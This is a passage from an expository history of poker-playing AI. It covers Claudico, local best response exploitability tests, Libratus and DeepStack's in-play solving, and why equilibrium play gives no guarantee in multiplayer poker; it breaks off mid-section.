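People disagreed about whether to call this a win or a tie. Spice and Watts, writing for Carnegie Mellon and the casino that hosted the match, called it a "statistical tie", and Science News' *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game* reported a statistical draw. Card Player's *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World's Top Bot* reported that the humans won by more than 7,300 big blinds. Ganzfried, although he was on the losing side, called it "a relatively decisive win for the humans". He reports that the result was statistically significant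 at the 90% level but not at the usual 95%.

Calling such a result a "tie" is misleading. A true margin of zero is barely consistent with the data, but so is a human edge of 18 bb/100, which is about as far above the measured figure as zero is below it. Poker players also accept weaker evidence when judging one another. Earlier that year Kim had beaten another specialist, Nick Frame, by 13.87 bb/100 over 15,000 hands. Assuming a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, Kim's margin was only 1.3 standard errors, weaker evidence than the professionals had against Claudico.

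Later that year, Brown and Sandholm (2015) described Claudico as the first program to play no-limit hold'em "at a competitive level" with the very best humans. That description seems generous, because Claudico lost at nearly twice the rate at which a strong professional usually wins.

### The weaknesses the players found

Some of Claudico's habits looked like obvious mistakes. Its name is Latin for "I limp", and it limped in close to 10% of hands, opening by only matching the big blind. Poker manuals have long told beginners never to do this. Claudico also made bets of a tenth of the pot or ten times the pot, where a person would usually bet between half the pot and the full pot. Polk said that nobody would bet $19,000 to win $700.

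However, the players' own analysis suggested that Claudico had made money on the hands it limped. Kim told Ganzfried after the match that the huge bets had been profitable too, but the makers had already removed them partway through the match.

They had a theoretical reason for doing so. Suppose the shared cards include three spades and Claudico wants to bluff with a worthless hand. A hand containing the three of spades is better for this than one containing the three of clubs, because the opponent is then less likely to hold the two spades needed for a flush. This matters a lot when the bet is huge, since the opponent will call only with very strong hands. Claudico grouped the two worthless hands together and so bluffed with them equally often. Polk considered this a significant weakness, and the makers came to agree during the match. Yet if Kim was right, the huge bets were winning money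 anyway, and removing them may have made the program worse.

Polk's main criticism was that Claudico misread bets. In one hand, Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit and folded before the flop after putting in about half of its 20,000 chips. It could have called about 10,000 more to win 30,000, and such a call gains chips on average if it wins more than 25% of the time. Claudico's hand would have won about 33% of the time against the opponent's pair of nines. But the translation rule had rounded down the opponent's raise, so Claudico was using a strategy for a player who had put in only 7,000. That player would have to call 13,000 to win 27,000 and would need to win 32.5% of the time, so folding would be reasonable.

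In another hand, a human raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in Claudico's small game. The rule had about a 3% chance of treating this as a call, and it did. Claudico then folded a strong hand on the next round, though it had already bet about three quarters of its stack. Ganzfried reviewed the logs of both hands with Polk, who agreed that each fold would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size Claudico's strategy assumed.

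Polk identified a specific error, and the program's records confirmed it. This is much better evidence of a real weakness than the players had in the Polaris match, where Eslami sensed a flaw that the corrected results do not support. But nobody measured how much of the 9.16 bb/100 came from misread bets. The makers also removed the huge bets and used a supercomputer to refine the program's strategy throughout the event, so the professionals did not face one fixed strategy for all 80,000 hands.

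Claudico already had a partial fix. In the last betting round, it computed a new strategy for the current situation using the true size of the pot. Polk thought this was the strongest part of its play. But Claudico still relied on its precomputed strategy in the three earlier rounds, where it made both bad folds.

### Nearly equal in competition

The Annual Computer Poker Competition showed which bots beat which, and by 2016 the best no-limit entries were nearly equal. The three leaders were Baby Tartanian8, by Brown and Sandholm; Slumbot, by the independent programmer Eric Jackson; and Act1, by Tim Reiff.

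Even their order was hard to establish. In February, Spice (2016), in *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest*, announced that Baby Tartanian8 had come third in the event's instant run-off ranking, which repeatedly eliminates the program with the lowest winnings. Six months later Waugh (2016), as organiser, withdrew that result in *ACPC 2016*. The extra matches meant to separate the top four programs had all used the same sequence of cards, because he had given the dealing software random seeds in the wrong format. After new matches with fresh cards, Baby Tartanian8 was first, Slumbot second and Act1 third.

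In the corrected results, Slumbot lost to the winner by 12 mbb/hand, and Act1 lost to the other two by an average of 17. No match among the three had a margin above 24. These small margins don't show whether the programs were all approaching perfect play, with little left to gain. In the limit game, researchers could test this by calculating the exact best response, but the no-limit game was far too large for that.

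### Local best response

In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016), Lisý and Bowling introduced local best response, a substitute that needs little computation. This adversary plays ordinary hands against a frozen copy of a bot and chooses each action by a short calculation.

The calculation starts with the bot's *range*, the probability that it holds each possible pair of private cards. Before the betting, pairs that include one of the adversary's cards have probability zero, and the rest are equally likely. Each time the bot acts, the adversary updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using how often the bot would take that action with each pair. Suppose the bot is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and bets 90% of the time with the strong one and 30% with the weak one. If it bets, the chance of a strong hand rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15)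 = 75%. The adversary does this for all 1,326 pairs, without grouping any of them.

When it is the adversary's turn, it looks only one action ahead. It assumes that the bot may fold immediately, but that otherwise both players will check or call until the end of the hand. Folding is worth zero, because chips already in the pot are gone. The value of a bet is

f × P + (1 − f) × [w × (P + b) − (1 − w) × (c + b)]

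Here P is the pot, b is the bet, and c is the number of chips the adversary must first add to match an earlier bet. The bot folds with probability f, and w is the adversary's chance of winning against the hands the bot doesn't fold.

Suppose the pot is 100 and nobody has bet in this round, so c is zero. The adversary considers betting 100. From the bot's strategy it calculates that the bot will fold 60% of the time, and that the adversary will win 20% of the time when the bot calls. The bet is then worth

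0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × [0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100] = 60 − 16 = 44 chips

The adversary compares the bet with checking. Suppose its hand would win 35% of the time against the bot's whole range. Checking is then worth 35 chips, which is less than the bet is worth, so it bets. All the profit comes from folds, because the bet loses an average of 40 chips when the bot calls. If the bot folded less than 2/7 of the time (about 29%), betting would be worse than giving up the hand.

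The assumption about checks and calls is unrealistic, because either player may bet again later. It can make the adversary choose worse actions, but it cannot inflate the result, because Lisý and Bowling count the chips the adversary actually wins over a large number of hands. These winnings are therefore a lower bound on the bot's exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs, each across 50,000 hands played from both seats. Two were Alberta's Hyperborean bots from 2013 and 2014, and the others were Slumbot and Act1 from 2016. They also tested an experimental bot that did not group its cards. Baby Tartanian8 was not available in time. Its makers had used purification, which replaces a mixture of actions with the single most likely one, to fit the competition's limit on disk space. Lisý and Bowling expected this to make it highly exploitable.

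The table shows how much the adversary won, in mbb/hand, with different sets of bets. When it bet only from round 3, it checked or called in the first two rounds. The 95% margins of error range from 37 to 152.

| Bot | Fold and call only | Pot-size and all-in bets, from round 3 | 56 bet sizes, from round 1 | 56 bet sizes, from round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 619 | 5,062 |
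| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| Experimental bot, no card grouping | −424 | −536 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

After allowing for luck, every competition bot was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750. In the limit game, the strategies Polaris used in 2008 were exploitable for at most 264. No-limit bots can do so much worse than a player who always folds because they can lose 200 big blinds through a single mistake, while that player never loses more than one blind on a hand.

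The table also reverses part of the competition ranking. Act1 lost to Slumbot head-to-head, but the adversary's largest win was 3,302 against Act1 and 4,020 against Slumbot. These figures are lower bounds on each bot's exploitability, so a stronger adversary might reverse the order again.

### Card groups and missing bets

Experiments with Hyperborean suggest that misread bets were not the main reason it lost to local best response. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes the results of local best response to bet translation, and Polk saw misread bets as Claudico's biggest weakness. But Lisý and Bowling knew which bet sizes the Alberta bots had in their small games, so they ran the adversary with only those sizes. The bots then had nothing to translate and never misread the pot, yet they still lost 4,743 and 4,789 mbb/hand. Allowing the 56 sizes raised the 2013 bot's loss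 to 5,062 and did not increase the 2014 bot's loss.

The bots had also come close to equilibrium within their small games, which leaves card grouping as the main cause. A bot must play all the hands in a group the same way. Suppose it faces a pot-sized bet and can call 100 chips to win 200. Half of the hands in a group would win 20% of the time and the other half 60%. The group wins 40% overall, so calling earns an average of 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100 = 20 chips, and the bot calls with every hand in the group. If it could tell the hands apart, it would fold the weaker half and call with the stronger half, earning 80 chips half of the time, or 40 on average. Errors like this recur throughout the game, and the adversary can target them because it knows its own cards exactly and has the correct probabilities for the bot's.

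Polk probably noticed the other problem, folding after putting half the stack in the pot, because it is more obviously a mistake. A player would need to see the bot's cards many times to detect that it calls slightly too often with one kind of hand, since no single call looks wrong.

The experimental bot shows that bet translation can also cause large losses on its own. Its makers dropped card grouping, but to fit the solution in memory they allowed only four actions (fold, call, bet the pot and go all-in) and used stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200. The bot was close to perfect against an opponent restricted to the same four actions, since even a best response could win only 90 mbb/hand. An adversary that could use 56 bet sizes won 2,403, and one with just the minimum bet, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in still won 1,849. In these tests the bot always treated a given unplanned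 bet size as the same planned one. Choosing at random between two planned sizes, as Claudico did, reduced the loss only to about 1,981.

The bots' makers had limited memory, which they could use to distinguish more hands or include more bet sizes. An informed opponent could win thousands of mbb/hand by exploiting whichever they neglected.

### What the adversary misses

The same experimental bot shows how badly local best response can underestimate exploitability. When the adversary had only the bot's own four actions, it lost 536 mbb/hand, although a full best response with those actions would have won 90. The adversary itself won 2,403 mbb/hand after it gained other bet sizes and waited until round 3 to use them.

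Local best response fails because it takes whatever looks best immediately. Against a bot that calls every bet, the ideal plan is to wait until all the cards are out and go all-in with the better hand, which wins 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response goes all-in as soon as it is more likely than not to win, so it wins only 34 when it may bet from the start. Early betting makes the competition bots fold hands on which they would have lost more later, so local best response won just 763 from Slumbot with 56 bet sizes in every round, but 3,763 when it had to wait.

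Giving the adversary more options can therefore make it worse at finding weaknesses. *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020) reports an extreme case with a learning program for no-limit hold'em. Local best response could not exploit the program when allowed to fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in, but it beat the program when allowed only to fold or call. Timbers and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the adversary's hand-made estimate of how the rest of a hand will go. Their own method uses a learned estimate instead.

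None of this weakens the finding about the 2016 bots, because a missed opportunity only makes a lower bound too low.

### An opponent that reads the strategy

A defender of these bots could reply that no human could play like this adversary, because before each decision it needs the action the bot would take with every hand the bot might hold. Jackson and Reiff had to supply their programs and build an interface so that Lisý and Bowling could query them. A professional sees only the bets, and the bot's cards in hands that reach a showdown.

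The reply is right about human winnings. Claudico's human opponents won about 92 mbb/hand, which is 3% of the 3,180 that local best response won from the least exploitable competition bot. Nobody ran local best response on Claudico, but its makers had built it by the same method. The 3,180 figure therefore doesn't indicate how much a strong player would have won from such a bot.

Humans can still obtain some of the adversary's information. In the worked example, the bet makes money because the bot folds 60% of the time, and anyone can count folds without seeing a card. Estimating that frequency to within ten percentage points takes about 0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96 / 0.1)² ≈ 92 observations. A rough estimate is often enough, because the bet would be better than giving up even if the bot folded only 40% of the time. But the same situation almost never comes up 92 times in no-limit poker, so a player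 has to combine situations that look similar, and the bot may not treat them alike. Working out which hands the bot bets with is even harder, because it reveals so few of them.

A program can keep playing a bot for longer than a human would. *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes an adversary that learns a near-best response purely by playing the bot. It needs a great many hands, so the bot's owner can hinder it by limiting play. These bots were safe from human opponents partly because their strategies were secret and the number of hands was small. Anyone with a copy of the program could have examined its strategy and played as many hands as they liked.

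Lisý and Bowling concluded that bots would need "a substantial paradigm shift" to come close to equilibrium in the full no-limit game. Their evidence supports this, because finer card groups and more bet sizes take up the same limited memory. The solution was to compute a fresh strategy during play for the actual cards and pot, as Claudico had done, but not only in the last round.

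## Libratus and DeepStack: solving during play and repairing overnight

By early 2017 two poker programs could compute new strategies during play, well before the last betting round. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon after scrapping Claudico, and the Alberta group built DeepStack with colleagues in Prague. Both teams faced a problem that chess programmers do not have, because a poker program that analyses a position without knowing how the players reached it can create new weaknesses in its strategy.

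### Why one part of a hand cannot be solved alone

When a hand reaches the third betting round, the shared cards, the pot and every bet so far are public. The program can use its own strategy to calculate how likely it would be to hold each pair of cards after those bets. It can't do this for the opponent, because the opponent's likely cards depend on which hands they would have folded or bet differently in earlier rounds.

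*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) uses a game called Coin Toss to illustrate the difficulty. Player 1 sees how a coin landed, but Player 2 does not. Player 1 can then sell the coin or play on. Selling is worth 0.50 on average if the coin landed heads and −0.50 if it landed tails. If Player 1 plays on, Player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong.

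Suppose Player 2 considers only the guessing stage and assumes that heads and tails are equally likely. Every guess then breaks even, so always guessing heads seems as good as any other strategy. But if Player 2 does that, Player 1 can average 0.75 per game by selling for 0.50 when the coin shows heads and playing on when it shows tails, which wins 1 every time.

Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time. Player 1 then averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 by playing on with heads and 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50 by playing on with tails. These equal the selling prices, so Player 1 averages zero overall whatever they do. If the selling prices were swapped, Player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing stage would be the same.

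Earlier bots that solved the end of a hand during play assumed that the opponent had followed the bot's precomputed strategy up to that point. In Coin Toss, if that strategy implied that 51% of the coins reaching the guessing stage showed heads, Player 2 would guess heads every time. An opponent could exploit this by departing from the assumed strategy. Brown and Sandholm call this approach "unsafe" in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*.

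In the safe approach, the program estimates what each hand the opponent might hold was already worth, then calculates a new strategy against an imaginary opponent who can either take that amount or play on. In Coin Toss the amounts are 0.50 for heads and −0.50 for tails. Player 1 does better by playing on with tails if Player 2 guesses heads more than 25% of the time, and by playing on with heads if Player 2 guesses heads less often. The calculation therefore has Player 2 guess heads 25% of the time.

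Brown and Sandholm tested both approaches in poker games small enough to calculate an exact best response. The program solved the last betting round afresh when play reached it. The table gives the exploitability of the resulting strategies in mbb/hand.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed strategy only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
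| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving did best in one of the three games, but in another it made the program almost ten times as exploitable as it was with no solving during play. Safe solving cut exploitability by more than three quarters in all three.

### How Libratus handled a bet

Libratus started from a precomputed strategy for a smaller game, which its makers called the blueprint. Spice (2017), in *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*, puts the computation at about 15 million core hours, nearly twice what Cepheus needed. The blueprint distinguished every hand in the first two betting rounds, but in the last round it sorted 2.4 billion possible card combinations into 1.25 million groups.

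In the last two rounds, Libratus used the blueprint, with those coarse groups, only to estimate what each opposing hand was worth. These estimates became the alternative payoffs. It then solved the rest of the hand using the real pot and treating every hand separately, which avoided the grouping errors that had hurt the 2016 competition bots so badly.

When the opponent bet an amount that was missing from this calculation, Libratus re-solved the rest of the hand with that exact amount included. Suppose it had planned for bets of 100 and 200, and the opponent bets 150. If a hand would have been worth 40 chips to the opponent after a bet of 100 and 55 after a bet of 200, Libratus looks for a reply that limits that hand's value to about 55. If it can do this for every hand, the opponent gains nothing by betting an unplanned amount. In a small test game where the opponent could use one unplanned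 bet size, rounding that bet to a planned size left the program exploitable for 1,465 mbb/hand. Re-solving after the bet reduced this to 119 mbb/hand.

Libratus could also let an opponent win more with some hands than with others. A seven and a two of different suits is the worst starting hand, and a good player folds it immediately. An opponent who reaches the third round with it has already given up value, so Libratus can let that hand win a little more, as long as playing it remains a mistake overall. Libratus can then defend better against hands the opponent is likely to hold. In Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), Sandholm gave the example of a player whose errors have cost $372. Libratus could give back up to $372 and be no worse off than before those errors.

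Solving during play accounted for most of Libratus's strength against other programs. With the blueprint alone, it lost to Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 competition winner, by 8 ± 15 mbb/hand. The full system beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 ± 28 mbb/hand.

But the protection had two gaps. Libratus used unsafe solving once per hand, when it first reached the third round, because that method worked well in practice and needed less preparation. In the first two rounds, it usually played from the blueprint and rounded unplanned bets to the nearest planned size, as older bots did. Its makers included many bet sizes for those rounds to keep the rounding errors small.

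### How DeepStack handled a bet

DeepStack, which had no blueprint, solved part of the hand before each decision and discarded the solution after acting (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, *DeepStack*, 2017). It kept only its own range and, for each hand the opponent might hold, an upper limit on what that hand should be able to win from then on. These limits served the same purpose as Libratus's alternative payoffs.

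When the opponent bet, DeepStack ran a new calculation with the actual bet and pot and looked for a strategy that kept every opposing hand under its ceiling. The ceilings could stay the same because they already limited what the opponent could win with any action, including one DeepStack had never considered. DeepStack therefore never had to round the opponent's bets.

Solving from the first round to the end of the hand would have taken too long, so in the first two rounds DeepStack looked ahead only to the end of the current round. Neural networks, programs trained on examples, then estimated what each hand would be worth in the rest of the game. To train them, the researchers generated and solved ten million random situations after the fourth shared card and one million after the first three. DeepStack also considered only folding, calling, going all-in and two or three other bets. These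 limits left about 10^7 decision points to solve at a time, which took less than five seconds on a single graphics card.

### Twenty days in Pittsburgh

Libratus played Dong Kim, Jason Les, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in heads-up no-limit, from 11 to 30 January 2017. Kim and Les had also played Claudico. Spice reports that betting sites had made Libratus a 4-to-1 to 5-to-1 underdog.

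The match lasted 120,000 hands, 50% more than in 2015, and again used duplicate dealing. The four players shared $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest depended on how much better each did than the lowest-placed player, so they had a reason to try even when the team was losing.

Libratus won 1,766,250 chips. With a big blind of 100 chips, that is 14.7 bb/100, or 147 mbb/hand, about three times what a strong professional usually wins. It beat all four players individually. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that a margin this large would occur by luck about once in 5,000 matches between equal players. That p-value implies a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds per hand and a margin of error of about 8 bb/100.

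The calculation treats the hands as independent, as though two fixed players had met 120,000 times. Brown and Sandholm note that both sides adapted during the match, and say they give the figure to provide some intuition about luck. The exact odds are therefore doubtful, but that hardly matters for deciding who won, since the lead was more than three standard errors.

### The players' search for weaknesses

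The humans spent their evenings comparing notes and studying the day's hands, which Carnegie Mellon supplied. At first this seemed to work. The South China Morning Post's *The world's best poker bot is learning, now crushing humanity again* reports that wins on days four and six cut their deficit from $193,000 in play money to $51,000.

After the sixth day, the players decided to reraise almost every hand before the flop because they believed that Libratus responded badly to one size of reraise, and they lost heavily. Les and Kim told Engadget that they had also been unlucky, but Brown thought the weakness had never existed. He called it "just noise in their data" in an interview with Pempus for *Poker Bot That Dominated Humans In Heads-Up Could Soon Win At Six-Max*.

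Professionals who play online normally use software that displays statistics on their opponents, but the four who played Libratus in Pittsburgh did not have it. McAulay told Engadget that without those numbers they couldn't tell whether Libratus was really folding less or they were being paranoid. Estimating even one folding frequency accurately can take about 90 observations of the same situation.

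Brown told Pempus that the players had correctly noticed Libratus responding poorly to certain sizes of opening raise. The developers had known about this before the match and thought it unimportant, but it proved to be "a fairly substantial hole". This is stronger evidence of a human discovery than Eslami's remark about Polaris, because the program's own developers confirmed the flaw. Nobody has published how much the players won from it.

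### Three repairs a night

The opening raises exposed the weak point in Libratus's design, its rounding of bet sizes in the early rounds. In Brown's example, the blueprint contained raises to 2.5 and 3 big blinds, so Libratus would respond to a raise to 2.75 as if it were 3. That response was reasonable but not the best, and the players could use the same size repeatedly.

Each night an algorithm listed the bet sizes the four humans had used in the first betting round. It gave priority to those they used most often and those furthest from any size in the blueprint. It chose three, the number the available computers could usually handle in 24 hours, and calculated an equilibrium response to each. If a calculation had settled well enough by morning, Libratus added the new response to its blueprint. Aupperlee (2017), in *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world*, reports that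 big holes sometimes took more than a day to fix.

Libratus's overnight repairs were less of a response to defeat than Sandholm's public descriptions suggest. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, he said an algorithm analysed which holes the professionals had "identified and exploited" and patched the top three. But the method in Brown and Sandholm's paper ranks bet sizes by how often people used them and how far they were from a planned size, without checking whether the bets were winning. A popular but unprofitable size could therefore lead to a repair, so the number of repairs does not measure how many real weaknesses the humans found. The nightly process would also have missed a flaw unrelated to unplanned bets, such as folding too often to an ordinary raise.

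### The suspicions, and the makers' answer

*CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017) quotes Chou as saying during the match that whenever the players found a weakness, "the weakness disappears the next day". Some players thought Libratus was adapting to their individual styles or playing a different strategy against each one. SiliconANGLE (2017) reports that some also wondered whether the developers were adjusting it by hand at night. Kim said it felt as if the program could see his cards, though Nautilus quotes him as adding that he was not accusing it of cheating.

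During the match, Sandholm said only that the supercomputer kept producing improved strategies and that the details had to wait until play was over. The players were right that Libratus was changing, but they had to guess how. Brown said afterwards that all four had faced the same program and that nobody had told it to reraise or fold more often. Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, add that it never used its opponents' cards, even when a showdown revealed them.

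Libratus did tailor a small part of its play to the person it was facing, although most of the repairs would have worked against anyone. For some repairs, it computed its response on the assumption that the opponent would always choose the new bet size. Brown and Sandholm describe this as riskier and even exploitative, and they let Libratus use such a response only against an opponent who chose that size most of the time.

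Kim told Aupperlee that the humans were "literally one step behind Libratus every day". He said that either the hole they had found wasn't a hole or Libratus had patched it.

### What the repairs contributed

The match bears on the fourth premise of the case for strong players, that they can find a winning method and profit from it before anyone corrects the error it exploits. The players found a real error but were never ahead in the match. They needed days of hands to tell a real pattern from luck, while the correction took a night or a few nights.

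It is less clear that the repairs decided the result. Libratus led by 459,154 chips after 49,240 hands, a rate of 9.3 bb/100, and won the remaining 70,760 hands at 18.5 bb/100. Luck could easily explain the difference of about 9 bb/100, which has a standard error of about 8 because the standard deviation is 14 big blinds per hand. The difference looks larger if one starts counting after day six, but day six stands out only because it was the humans' best moment. The players were also tired, and Kim admitted to making big mistakes late in the match. Nobody ran the experiment that would settle the matter, in which equally strong players face a copy of Libratus without the nightly repairs.

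Libratus's play in the later rounds probably mattered at least as much. Sandholm said the professionals bet more aggressively early in the hand as the match went on, and he thought they were trying to avoid the late rounds, where Libratus solved the exact situation it faced. If he was right, they were attacking the part of the program that still rounded bets, which was also the only part it repaired overnight.

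Brown contrasted the match with the one in 2015, telling Pempus that his team had underestimated how much of the humans' margin over Claudico came from exploiting it. His example, that they had raised whenever it limped, is doubtful, because the players' own analysis found that Claudico made money on the hands it limped. Tests before the match support his broader point better. Libratus beat Claudico by 10 to 12 bb/100 without trying to exploit it, while the 2015 professionals had beaten Claudico by 9 bb/100 partly by exploiting specific weaknesses. If Libratus had fewer such weaknesses, one would expect it to beat the humans.

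### DeepStack's professionals and its computer adversary

DeepStack had played human opponents a few weeks earlier, in November and December 2016. The International Federation of Poker helped recruit 33 self-described professionals from 17 countries. The researchers asked each to play 3,000 hands online within four weeks. Only 11 finished, one of them after the deadline.

DeepStack won 492 mbb/hand over 44,852 hands. After correction for luck using AIVAT, it won 486 ± 40 mbb/hand and was ahead of all 11 players who finished. Martin Sturc did best among them, losing 70 ± 119 mbb/hand, so he may have been its equal. Phil Laak, who had helped beat Polaris in 2007, lost 212 mbb/hand.

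DeepStack's win rate is more than three times Libratus's, but the gap reflects weaker opponents more than better play. Two of DeepStack's 11 opponents lost about 1,000 mbb/hand, more than the 750 they would have lost by folding every hand. Brown and Sandholm point out that these professionals did not specialise in heads-up no-limit. Financial Advisor reports that Alberta's Michael Bowling conceded Libratus had faced better players. DeepStack's opponents also had weaker incentives, since only the top three received prizes, which ranged from 1,250 to 5,000 Canadian dollars.

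The Alberta researchers had better evidence from local best response, the computer adversary that had won thousands of mbb/hand from the competition bots. They gave it access to DeepStack's full strategy. The table shows its winnings in mbb/hand, with losses as negative numbers. In every column, it checked or called in the rounds before it was allowed to bet.

| Bot | Pot-size and all-in bets, from round 3 | 56 bet sizes, in round 3 | 56 bet sizes, in round 2 |
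|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3,852 | 4,675 | 983 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | 3,763 | 1,227 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,597 | 3,302 | 847 |
| Experimental bot, no card grouping | −536 | 2,403 | 1,008 |
| DeepStack | −383 | −775 | −602 |

DeepStack's margins of error range from 214 to 255, so the adversary clearly lost in all three settings. The adversary also lost when it could only fold or call. The most useful comparison is the experimental bot, which also beat the adversary in the first column but lost badly once the adversary could choose bet sizes that the bot had to round. DeepStack, which did not have to round, still won. The researchers chose the last column to target the second round, where DeepStack relied most on its neural networks, and found no weakness there either.

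This is good evidence that solving during play removed the flaws that had made older bots easy to beat. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of flaws, because local best response looks only one action ahead and can lose to a bot that is quite exploitable. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not prove DeepStack flawless. They write that either DeepStack was much less exploitable than its predecessors or finding its weaknesses would take a more sophisticated search.

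### From unbeaten to unexploitable

Sandholm and Brown said in a question session with readers that exact game-theoretic play would be unbeatable, but the full game was too large to solve, so Libratus only approximated it. The Libratus and DeepStack teams both proved theorems about how good such an approximation can be.

Brown and Sandholm's theorem compares Libratus's method with the best possible strategy for the later part of a hand, given the same blueprint for the earlier part. If the estimates of what opposing hands are worth are never off by more than Δ, the method is at most 2Δ more exploitable than that ideal. For example, errors of up to 20 mbb would add at most 40 mbb/hand. But nobody knows how large Δ was in the full game. The bound also leaves out errors in the early rounds, where the humans found one, and the unsafe calculation at the start of the third round.

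For DeepStack, the corresponding bound is

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

Here ε is the largest error in the neural networks' estimates, T is the number of rounds of CFR in each calculation, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Better estimates and longer calculations therefore push exploitability toward zero. However, the proof assumes that DeepStack considers every legal bet. It considered only a handful in order to play at human speed, and Moravčík and colleagues say that this voids the guarantee.

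The theorems give good reason to expect that these methods produce less exploitable strategies than rounding and grouping did, and experiments in small games support this. But they don't show how exploitable Libratus or DeepStack is in the full game, and nobody calculated it. The makers of Libratus also report no test with local best response.

A few weeks after the match, Brown told Pempus that nobody knew how far Libratus was from perfect play, but guessed that a perfect bot might beat it by 15 bb/100, or anywhere between 5 and 50. The central guess is slightly more than Libratus's own margin over the professionals. If it was about right, Libratus's exploitability, the amount a best response would win against it, was at least 150 mbb/hand and perhaps far more, because a perfect bot plays an equilibrium strategy, which does not try to exploit its opponent. Cepheus, for instance, won far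 less from Polaris's equilibrium strategy than a best response would have.

The match could have revealed a weakness of that kind only if people could find it. Each professional played 30,000 hands over twenty days against a program whose early-round strategy changed overnight. They could study the hands they had played, but they couldn't test how Libratus would play a situation of their choosing or train an adversary against a frozen copy. Outsiders couldn't do either later, because Brown and Sandholm withheld the code. They reasoned that people play this game for money and that the risk of releasing the code outweighed the benefits.

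Libratus was thus much harder for a human to exploit than Claudico, and four of the best players failed to do so in this match. Their failure supports the claim that strong specialists could no longer beat the best bot at this form of poker. The match doesn't show whether a trained program could have beaten Libratus, and Brown's own estimate implies that some strategy would.

### Scoring the five-year forecast

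The 2011 forecast that bots would pass humans within five years was nearly right. DeepStack beat its professional opponents in December 2016, and Libratus beat the specialists at the end of January 2017, less than a year after the forecast's deadline.

No bot was shown to be good enough by the deadline. The best candidate was Baby Tartanian8, which had just led the 2016 competition, but it never played a comparable match against professionals. The forecast was therefore slightly too early for heads-up no-limit. It was further off for poker in general, because no program had yet beaten strong professionals in six-player games.

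## Six-player poker, where equilibrium play carries no guarantee

Six-player no-limit hold'em is the most widely played form of poker, and it may have no unbeatable strategy for a bot to learn. In a two-player game, an equilibrium strategy protects a player against anything the opponent does. With three or more players, an opponent can switch strategies in a way that earns them nothing but costs the equilibrium player money, which goes to someone else at the table. Two opponents who switch together can cost that player even more.

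*Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents* (Abou Risk and Szafron, 2010) gives a small example. Three players each put in one chip and secretly choose heads or tails. If all three choose the same side, they take their chips back. Otherwise, the two who match split the third player's chip. When everyone chooses at random with equal chances, each player averages zero and nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them always choose heads, the third, still choosing at random, loses a chip every time they choose tails, which averages half a chip per game.

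No other strategy would have protected the third player. Someone who chooses heads with probability p loses an average of 1 − p chips against two opponents who always choose heads, and p chips against two who always choose tails. For any p, at least one of those losses is half a chip or more. The two opponents can cause such a loss without conspiring, if they happen to share a habit. So no strategy in this game guarantees the zero that everyone averages in equilibrium, and the first premise of the argument that bots will soon be unexploitable fails.

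### Equilibria that do not fit together

Players can also do badly when all of them play equilibrium strategies. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand game, in which players simultaneously pick points on a ring, each trying to be as far as possible from the others. In equilibrium the players are equally spaced, but there are infinitely many such arrangements, so players who choose theirs independently may not end up equally spaced.

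*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes the original three-player version. The ring is an island with twelve places, arranged like the hours on a clock. Each player earns, in dollars, the number of places to the next stand clockwise plus the number to the next stand counterclockwise, so equally spaced stands earn $8 each.

Suppose one player works out the equilibrium at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock and sets up at 12. A second works out the one at 1, 5 and 9 and sets up at 1, and the third works out the one at 2, 6 and 10 and sets up at 2. The stand at 1 o'clock earns $2 and its neighbours earn $11 each, although all three players calculated correctly. If each player picked an arrangement and a place in it at random, they would end up equally spaced on average once in 72 games.

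The competition repeated the game for 100 rounds, so the bots could learn where the others tended to stand. If two players stand on opposite sides of the island, the third earns $6 wherever it stands, and the two share the other $18. Random play produces such a pair in about 23% of rounds. Bots written by different teams, which could communicate only by where they stood, produced one in 67.6% of rounds in the first year and 96.7% in the second. In a trial before the competition, a program that never moved beat several sophisticated ones, presumably because it was easy to pair up with.

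### An error that somebody else pays for

Poker has a less obvious version of the same problem. In *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) worked out by hand a set of equilibria for a game with four cards, numbered 1 to 4. The three players each put in a chip and get one card, and the rules allow only one bet of one chip.

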